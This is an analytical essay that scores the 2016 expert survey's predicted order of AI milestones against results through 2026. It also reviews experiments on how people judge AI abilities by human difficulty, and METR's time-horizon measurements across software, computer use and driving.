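The Putnam is a six-hour exam for North American undergraduates, with 12 questions worth ten points each. Entrants are mostly good at mathematics, but many score almost nothing. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. Those questions had been public for a year. The start-up Axiom ran a cleaner test in December 2025, giving its system the new questions on the day of the exam. The system produced computer-checked proofs for eight of the 12 within the time limit and for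 all 12 within days. The 2016 forecast had put this level of performance at about 2050.

Research mathematics followed within a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can break down even when the flow starts out smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 autonomous AI agents found the solution under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The Straits Times's *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that this took them 88 hours. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean,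 a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Ten weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day, and it passed. The first half of Jack Morris's quip has therefore come true.

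These proofs may not meet the 2016 milestone, which requires a machine to prove theorems routinely and autonomously, and also to come up with the theorems. Top journals would undoubtedly want a solution to either problem. But the Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and the Clay Institute chose the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000, so neither proof shows that a machine can come up with a theorem worth proving.

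The proofs also differ in how autonomously the AI worked. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, by Alpöge's account, he guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which makes the proof a collaboration. The Navier–Stokes agents come closer to working alone, but *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports an allegation by researchers at New York University and Anthropic that OpenAI used leaked details of their research. The allegation doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but if it is true, people contributed more to the result than the number of agents suggests.

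"Feasible" is a looser standard than "done". A laboratory whose system can settle a Millennium problem could very likely get it to propose and prove ordinary publishable theorems within a year. The main score below therefore counts publishable mathematics as feasible from September 2026, while a stricter score counts it as unmet.

### Whether solving is enough

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies do harm by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians want to understand why things are true, and in their view a solution is only a proxy for that understanding.

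The Riemann proof, which came two months later, is an extreme example of what worried them, because mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have little idea why. Alpöge tried to turn the proof into something a person could read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the attempt, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages.

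The statement doesn't change the verdict on the milestone, which required proofs that top journals would publish. Requiring readable proofs now would change the criterion retroactively, since journals had accepted barely readable ones long before 2016. In 2005, the Annals of Mathematics published Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, although the referees could not check all of its computer calculations.

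William Thurston, an earlier winner of the medal, argued in 1994 that what mathematicians really produce is human understanding, so the medallists didn't invent this standard to keep machines out. Their statement is a good reply to the claim that AI has automated mathematics as a whole, because finding a proof and getting other people to understand it are different abilities. The 2016 survey asked for a date only for the first. A later survey could ask about the second, for example when mathematicians will routinely learn new methods from machine-written proofs and use them in their own work.

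### The order at the end of 2026

The remaining tasks are simpler to score. In July 2019 Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat top professionals at six-player poker. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari test in March 2020. OpenAI's Codex could write simple Python on request by August 2021. In March 2023 GPT-4 got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, an American high-school exam that includes essays.

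It is arguable whether AI can write a hit song yet. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", a song that journalists widely identified as AI-made, topped Billboard's chart of country music downloads. That chart isn't the Top 40, and a few thousand sales are enough to top it. But the survey asked for a song good enough to reach the Top 40, and listeners had already preferred Suno's songs to those of independent musicians. The task therefore counts as achieved in the main version of the scoring, though not in the stricter one. Nobody has shown that a machine can write a bestseller, because the experiments on fiction used passages of at most 450 words.

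No AI has yet met the StarCraft milestone as the survey worded it. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in October 2019, but it did not reliably beat the very best players, and it read the game's data directly instead of using the screen image.

| Task | Place in the 2016 forecast | Date, main version | Date, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 1 | July 2019 | July 2019 |
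| Laundry | 2 | Unmet (evidence to 2025) | Unmet |
| StarCraft 2 | 3 | Unmet | Unmet |
| Simple Python code | 4 | August 2021 | August 2021 |
| LEGO | 5 | Unmet (evidence to 2025) | Unmet |
| Atari | 6 | March 2020 | Unmet, since 57 games are not all of them |
| School essay | 7 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Hit song | 8 | November 2025 | Unmet |
| 5 km race | 9 | April 2026 | Unmet |
| Bestseller | 10 | Unmet | Unmet |
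| Putnam competition | 11 | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Publishable mathematics | 12 | September 2026 | Unmet |

Twelve tasks make 66 pairs, but a pair can't be scored if both tasks are unmet, because their order is still unknown. The main version leaves 60 pairs, of which 36 agree with the forecast and 24 disagree, for a rank correlation of (36 − 24)/60 = 0.20. The stricter version leaves 38 pairs, of which 25 agree and 13 disagree, for a correlation of (25 − 13)/38 = 0.32. In either version, a forecaster who ranked the tasks at random would do at least this well about one time in five.

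Laundry, StarCraft and LEGO account for 20 of the 24 disagreements in the main version, and the other nine tasks score 0.78. Laundry and LEGO both need skilled robot hands. Removing tasks because the forecast got them wrong is not a fair test of the forecast, but it shows where the errors were.

The main score depends heavily on the StarCraft verdict. DeepMind moved on after 2019, but perhaps it could have reached the milestone within another year, which would make it feasible by the survey's own definition. Dating StarCraft to October 2019 raises the main score from 0.20 to 0.43. The verdicts on laundry and LEGO matter less. If a robot managed either task during 2026, the main score would be between 0.17 and 0.30.

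Machines have now done seven of the nine non-physical tasks in the main version. Of the 21 pairs among those seven, 20 match the forecast order, and the only exception is that Atari came before Python. The dates were less accurate. The Putnam came 24 years early and publishable mathematics about 33 years early, though both still came after poker, essays and songs. The difficulty version therefore did fairly well at ordering mental tasks against one another, but badly at ordering them against manual work.

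### How later surveys reordered the tasks

Researchers had moved their forecasts for writing and mathematics earlier by late 2019, when Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey, with 296 researchers in the analysis. This time the survey asked when each milestone would be achieved and made public, not just when it would be feasible. That harder condition should have produced later dates, but 13 of the 18 repeated milestones got earlier ones. The forecast for the bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the forecast for the Putnam became 29 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may explain the change for the bestseller.

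Forecasts made shortly before the event weren't much more accurate. The researchers in the 2019 survey gave even odds that AI would achieve the Atari task by 2024. Five or six months later, DeepMind announced that it had done so.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2016 survey, repeated it with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of both. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the predicted dates became earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11. Compared with 2016, however, the dates were later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare.

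By 2023 the predicted order had improved, with researchers now expecting AI to write a hit song before it could fold laundry, and a bestseller before it could assemble a LEGO set. AI had still not done eight of the twelve tasks in the main version that October, so those eight provide a fresh test. On them, the 2016 order scores −0.36 and the 2023 order −0.18. Both scores are worse than guessing, though with only 22 usable pairs the difference between them could easily be due to chance. They are negative mainly because AI managed the Putnam and publishable mathematics but not laundry or LEGO.

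The 2023 survey also added seven tasks, two of which test the difficulty version almost perfectly. One was to install the electrical wiring in a new house, given the information an electrician would get. The other was to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. AI had to do both without further human input. The researchers surveyed expected it to do the wiring before the mathematics problem, which they put last of all 39 tasks.

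They even placed it after "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which they expected in 2047. The two forecasts are consistent, because a machine could beat people at everything they can do and still fail at something nobody has ever done. But the Navier–Stokes solution came less than three years after the survey, and nobody has shown a robot wiring a house. A strict reader of "without more input from humans" could still call both tasks unmet, because OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents.

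Another of the new tasks was to find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software. The researchers expected this later than laundry, LEGO, the Putnam and the robot race, but it came before all four. In August 2025 the finalists in a DARPA contest automatically found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source programs and supplied patches for 11 of them.

### What recent panels got right and wrong

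Forecasters again underestimated AI's performance in computer security in a survey about 2025, which Epoch AI scored afterwards. The 421 participants, mostly early in their careers and recruited through an AI newsletter and its social media account, predicted the best AI score on each of several tests by the end of that year. The table gives their median forecasts.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
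|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Security contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer chores (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The mathematics forecast was nearly perfect, helped by a new OpenAI model that scored 24% while the survey was still running. The forecast for a fifth test, of machine-learning research, was also very close, at 1.1 compared with a result of 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts. The security forecast had the largest error. Some participants seem to have reasoned that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

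The respondents did worse at predicting effects outside the tests. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological, chemical and nuclear misuse from medium to high, and it did. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, so they weren't sceptics. They also overestimated public worry, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

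A panel with more senior members also had trouble predicting the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a forecasting round that opened on 20 April 2026. One question concerned AI's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. It was then an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the round had closed, the evaluation group METR measured a new Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

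These questions measure how fast AI improves at work on a computer, so they can't show whether forecasters have learned where physical work belongs in the order. The panel's question about artificial general intelligence also excluded physical work, so AI could meet the definition even if robots still couldn't fold a shirt. It asked when AI would outperform most professionals at non-physical tasks, and the median expert said 2050.

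## Experiments on how people judge what AI can do

The AI researchers who expected robots to fold laundry decades before machines did mathematical research may have judged each task by how hard it is for people. Several experiments have tested whether people judge AI's abilities this way. Most participants were members of the public recruited online. They judged existing AI systems and were not asked to forecast the order in which abilities would arrive. The results can therefore show whether people reason in a way that would lead to the human benchmark assumption, but not whether forecasters reason this way.

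### Why an easy mistake looks so bad

Suppose a tutor takes on a pupil who is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong pupils answer 98% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones correctly, while weak pupils answer 80% and 20% correctly. Before seeing any work, the tutor should estimate a 45% chance that this pupil will answer a hard question correctly.

If the pupil then gets an easy question wrong, the chance that the pupil is strong falls from 50% to 9%, because a weak pupil is ten times as likely to make that mistake. The pupil's chance of getting a hard question right falls to 25%. A wrong answer to another hard question would have lowered it only to 34%, since strong pupils often miss those too. By contrast, a correct answer to a hard question raises the chance that the pupil is strong to 78%, while a correct answer to an easy one raises it only to 55%.

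Now suppose the tutor tries a chatbot that gets one question in five wrong, however easy or hard the question is. If the tutor knows this, a wrong answer to an easy question doesn't change the chatbot's 80% chance of getting a hard one right. If the tutor doesn't know how accurate the chatbot is, any mistake should lower the tutor's estimate of its accuracy, by the same amount whether the question was easy or hard. A tutor who lowers the estimate more after an easy mistake is judging the chatbot as if it were a pupil.

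### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics results

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge AI's abilities as they would a pupil's. They used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each question's difficulty for humans by the percentage of adults who got it wrong, with an average of about 42 adults answering each question. They also asked the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 each question once.

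ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right, compared with 67% for the adults. It missed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, which explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that this pattern holds for AI in general. They needed a system whose results did not follow human difficulty so that they could test whether people would expect it to do worse on questions that humans find harder.

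They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen adult. Neither group knew about the other. Each participant tried ten questions, estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the adult had answered each one correctly, and could earn a small bonus for accuracy.

| | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success of another adult | About 85% | About 30% |
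| Predicted success of ChatGPT | About 90% | About 65% |
| Actual success of ChatGPT | About 80% | About 80% |

Participants expected too much of ChatGPT on easy questions and too little on hard ones. As questions got harder, their predictions fell only about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. Many participants may have imagined ChatGPT as someone very good at mathematics, since the most optimistic tenth of those predicting a person's results gave almost the same slope as the ChatGPT group. The shallower slope might therefore not show that participants partly recognised how ChatGPT differs from a person.

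Dreyfuss and Raux then tested how people learn from a single result. Participants estimated the chance of success on a hard question, saw how ChatGPT or another person had done on a different question, and estimated again. The analysis included 809 people in the ChatGPT group and 231 in the group that judged a person.

Both groups reacted as the tutor would to a pupil. Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates imply that a success on a hard question raised expectations of ChatGPT by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, while a failure on an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. The difficulty of the question therefore mattered more in this experiment when ChatGPT succeeded, although its blunders on easy questions get a lot of attention. Raux gave a well-known example of such a blunder, chatbots miscounting the letter r in "strawberry",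 in an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025). Someone who judges AI as they would a pupil and sees it solve a famous mathematics problem will tend to assume that it can also do whatever people find easier.

### What projection costs

Dreyfuss and Raux also modeled people who project human difficulty completely onto AI and must decide which tasks to give it. These people never settle on using AI for only some tasks. Once they see AI beat people on hard tasks, they conclude that it is more able and must also beat people on easy ones. If AI improves gradually, they adopt it too late and then use it for too many tasks.

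An experiment in August 2024 tested this with two sets of questions. People got 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set right, while the AI got 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 questions, one at a time, to a person or to the AI and saw each result. They then decided who should answer ten more questions from each set. The table shows the average number of correct answers each decision would produce.

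| Decision | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People for easy questions, AI for hard ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for easy questions, people for hard ones | 8.9 |

Some participants saw the AI as "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers, while others saw it as a "black box" with no human features. Of the 59 people who saw Morgan, 34% gave it everything, compared with 15% of the 58 who saw the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best decision, compared with 73% in the black box group.

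The second difference is less certain. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the number who gave the AI everything, but it didn't lead more people to the best decision. Dreyfuss and Raux thought many participants had misjudged which set was harder for people, so they told the second sample which questions were grade-school level and which were high-school level.

Even with Morgan, just over half the participants split the work correctly, which nobody who projected human difficulty completely would do. Using AI for everything also led to only 1.2 fewer correct answers out of 20, while refusing to use it at all would have led to 4.3 fewer.

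### Strange mistakes from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a user's question to a stored question and returns the stored answer. People have checked these answers, so when Dewey makes a mistake, it typically gives good advice about the wrong subject.

Some of these mistakes look more reasonable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while an answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations like this, in which parents had rated the two answers equally useless but one misunderstanding far more reasonable than the other.

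In one experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw three useful answers from a chatbot called Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Half the participants saw useless answers that were reasonable misunderstandings, and the other half saw strange ones. Strange mistakes reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable mistakes did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey, but those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

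Every mistake came from the same chatbot, so participants who saw the strange ones had no better reason to distrust Dewey than the other participants did. But they knew little about Dewey and might reasonably have suspected that stranger mistakes come from worse chatbots. The experiment didn't compare chatbots, so it can't show whether that suspicion is wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that when people know little about a system, it may be entirely rational to start from how well a person would do, so they don't insist that projection is a bias.

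### Expecting AI to be equally good at everything

People also make assumptions about how AI's abilities in different subjects are related. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI system or another person. The researchers had chosen AI systems that were about as accurate as the people in each subject.

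Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to score 3.0 points more than they did, and another person to score 0.8 points more. By the end, those who saw the real scores after every set still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

Scores in the four subjects were about as closely related for the AI systems as for the people, but participants who saw the scores believed they were much more closely related for AI. When the weaker AI systems did worse than expected overall, participants lowered their estimates in all four subjects, even mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had been too low. They noticed some strengths and weaknesses, but far fewer than the scores showed.

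This belief fits the difficulty version of the human benchmark assumption, which treats AI as having a general level of ability that rises from easy tasks to hard ones. It fits the specialness version less well, because if all of AI's abilities rose together, there would be no reason to expect creativity to lag behind. But people may not apply the belief to every subject. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which people drew conclusions about a language model's ability in physics from its ability in mathematics, but not about its ability in literature.

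### Choices and time savings

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) found a related kind of projection in people's predictions of what AI would choose. In January 2025, the researchers gave 300 Americans nine decisions about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, then asked them to predict the average choice of an AI chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting for a human user.

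He and colleagues scored the predictions on an index from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the average prediction matched what people chose and 1 means that it matched what the AI chose. In one decision, participants could give some of 100 tokens to a stranger. On average they gave 27 and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. The average prediction was about a fifth of the way from the human choice to the AI's, for a score of 0.20. That was the highest of the nine scores, and the lowest was 0.08.

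Participants also projected their own preferences onto the AI. Someone who gave 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. People who used AI often were no more accurate than the rest.

These decisions have no right answers, so the index doesn't measure beliefs about ability. The instructions may also have encouraged participants to predict human-like choices by telling them that the AI was choosing on a person's behalf. Still, the results suggest that people use human behaviour to predict what AI will do even when difficulty isn't involved.

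Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked how much AI would help with everyday tasks. Their three studies, with 2,691 people, used 12 kinds of task, each in an easier and a harder form, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. Even the harder tasks took most people less than five minutes.

Participants predicted that a chatbot would save them 56 seconds per task on average. The real saving was under 8 seconds, too small to distinguish from chance. On the easier tasks, people who used the chatbot took 70 seconds and those who worked alone took 60. Chatbot users spent much of their time writing the request.

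The participants overlooked the time it takes to ask a chatbot, but they didn't misjudge what AI can do, since any current chatbot can add 27 and 56. The study is therefore only weak evidence about projection, but like He and colleagues' experiment, it gives little reason to think that using AI corrects people's expectations. In the third study, people who had just completed two tasks with the chatbot were more likely to believe it was faster, and they chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone.

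### What people call essential to being human

The specialness version depends on which abilities people regard as distinctively human, and the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that reading about AI can change this. They drew up a list of 20 human attributes (Simmons 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). They expected people to see ten of them as shared with AI, including using language, using logic and doing computations, and the other ten as distinctively human, including having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love.

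In a first survey, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on each of 20 attributes. They rated humans higher on all of them, even computation and memory, though the gap was small for the shared attributes. This is surprising because, in the experiments on mathematics and trivia, people expected AI to beat others. Perhaps people think of the best that humans can do when asked about humanity, and of an ordinary person when asked about a particular test.

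Santoro and Monin then had about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential to being human. They didn't rate the shared ones as less essential, although the researchers had expected them to. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin report the same pattern across four experiments with nearly 5,000 people, all run before ChatGPT became widely known.

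When people read that machines were acquiring logic and language, they put more weight on what they thought machines still lacked, but they did not dismiss logic or language. A single article can change these ratings, which is another reason to test the specialness version only on rankings that predate the machines.

Creativity wasn't on the list, so we can learn less about it from the experiments. For most of the distinctive attributes, it would also be hard to say when a machine had acquired them, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine feels love or is spiritual. Humour is one of the few that judges could test in a blind comparison.

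Other research does suggest that people connect creativity with human nature. *Improving the acceptability of social robots* draws on a study by the psychologist Nick Haslam and colleagues, in which creativity was among the traits, out of 80, that people most strongly regarded as part of human nature. Intelligence and talkativeness were also near the top. Chatbots are talkative too, so a trait can be part of human nature without being unique to people.

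*Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, by pilyoung, describes a 2024 study which found that people exposed to ChatGPT questioned whether the human mind was unique in its abilities, and even in its capacity to feel. If so, using AI may weaken the belief that some abilities are uniquely human, while reading news about AI makes people value those abilities more.

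Monin told Simmons that a whole range of skills "won't be taken over by AI" and that people would value them more. His experiments support the second prediction but provide no evidence about what AI will be able to do.

### Which jobs the public thinks are safe

Polls about jobs come closer to measuring the order in which people expect AI abilities to arrive. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether machines would do most of the work in various occupations within their lifetimes. About 77% thought this likely for fast-food workers and 65% for insurance claims processors, but only 36% for teachers and 20% for nurses. People evidently thought jobs involving care and personal contact were safer from automation than routine service and office work. This resembles the specialness version, though the distinctively human quality in these jobs is care rather than creativity.

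In 2024, Pew instead asked whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in particular occupations over the next 20 years. Nearly six in ten Americans expected fewer jobs for journalists, but only about a third expected fewer for truck drivers. Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, about six in ten expected fewer jobs for truck drivers. The public now considered driving safer from AI than a job built on writing, reversing the earlier order. But newspapers had been cutting staff for years before ChatGPT, so some respondents may have been thinking about the news business rather than about whether AI can write.

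## Measurements of whether tasks hard for people are hard for AI

Judging AI by human difficulty is reasonable if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. ChatGPT's results on school mathematics in 2023 showed almost no connection between how hard a question was for people and how hard it was for ChatGPT, but that was one system on one test. Much of the other evidence comes from METR, an evaluation group that measures AI's time horizons. METR judges a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, so its method works only where the difficulty version of the human benchmark assumption is roughly true.

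### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

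Skilled people with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts at these tasks, lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the average time (the geometric mean) of the people who succeeded. For about 20 tasks, researchers had to estimate it. AI systems then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted this formula to each system's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)))

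The horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and β measures how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the horizon is 100 minutes and β is 0.6. A 50-minute task is one doubling shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 65%. A 200-minute task is one doubling longer, and the chance is about 35%. For an 80% chance, the task must be 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 20 minutes. This fits the measurements, in which 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

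β matters more than the horizon for the human benchmark assumption. If β were 0, a system would do equally well on one-minute and one-day tasks, and the time a task takes people would not predict how hard it is for AI. With β at 0.6, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

### How well human time works for software

On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes people is a very good predictor of how often AI succeeds at it. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of this time explained about 80% of the variation between tasks in AI's average success. The relationship is this strong partly because the tasks vary enormously in length, and nearly any system will do better at recognising a file type than at a full day of programming.

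Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

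Human time is also a poor guide to which tasks of a given length a system can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across systems. When a system tried the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. A model based on human time alone predicts about 60%, so something besides length must make particular tasks hard for particular systems.

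The results also depend on whose time METR uses. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make fixes to METR's own software. AI's success rate was about what the contractors' times predicted, and lower than the maintainers' times predicted. In this research, therefore, "hard for people" means hard for a skilled newcomer.

Estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain even for newcomers, partly because METR's averages leave out the people who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon.

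By early 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models precisely. Cotra (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

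The November update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations to be useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person far less time than the longest programming tasks that models complete, so a long time horizon on checkable tasks doesn't mean that a model can do every shorter task.

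### Comparing software with other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and looked separately at Tesla's supervised driving system.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
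| Driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not applicable |

Tesla's system was improving by about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate it would improve 8-fold in five years, while a horizon that doubles every four months would grow about 33,000-fold.

METR measured driving differently, by how long the system drives on average before something goes wrong. This doesn't measure how hard a drive is for people, since a two-hour drive is usually no harder than a one-hour drive but gives the car twice as long to make a mistake. The acceptable failure rate is also lower for driving. A programmer can throw away a bad attempt and run the AI again, so success half the time is useful, but nobody would ride in a car that completed only half its trips. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that Tesla's system was improving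 more slowly than AI's programming, but it can't show which was further ahead. It also leaves out Waymo, which was already carrying passengers without a driver.

METR's figure for computer use can't show whether human time predicts what is hard for AI in that area, because METR assumed that it does. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, a test of simple computer chores, so it assumed that β was 0.6, as on its software tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce each score.

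*OSWorld 2.0* compares AI performance on 108 longer computer tasks with estimates of how long each would take a skilled person. Human difficulty partly predicted AI difficulty. Of the tasks that would take a person over two hours, 76% were hard for the AI models, compared with 57% of the medium-length tasks and 44% of those under half an hour. But only 11% of the tasks under half an hour were easy for the models. In one booking task, an advertisement drifts around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but the AI clicks where the button was in its last screenshot.

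METR's shortcut also gives a rough idea of whether AI has become as good at computer use as at software tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a checked version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes, and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where it takes about 1.6 hours. If every task took the median time and β were 0.6, these scores would imply horizons of about 13 and 20 minutes. The older Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on software, 35 to 55 times as long. These estimates are crude, and Opus 4.6's horizon is very uncertain, but they suggest that most of the gap METR found in 2025 remained in mid-2026.

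Across ordinary jobs, the time a task takes people seems to be an even weaker guide to how hard it is for AI. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a large survey from April 2026, experienced workers evaluated AI responses to thousands of labour-market tasks. A response counted as a success if it was good enough to use without human intervention. The success rate fell only slightly as tasks got longer.

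This result and METR's can both be right. METR's longer tasks typically require many steps that depend on one another, and a program checks the result, so one uncorrected mistake can ruin hours of work. But a worker reading a long report may consider it usable despite a few weak paragraphs. The survey also combined many occupations, and if AI is much better at some than at others, those differences could hide a link between task length and success within each occupation.

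AI may also perform very differently on tests than on real work in the same occupation. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty and a changing environment. AI did worse on the messier tasks, even compared with cleaner tasks that took people just as long, although it improved at a similar rate on both.

The writer Ramez Naam tried to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's work inside the companies. The 80% horizons implied by METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam extrapolated the METR horizons from another index of AI ability. If the ratios are roughly right, the difference between tidy and messy research tasks is about as large as the difference between software and computer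 chores.

### Where length is the wrong measure

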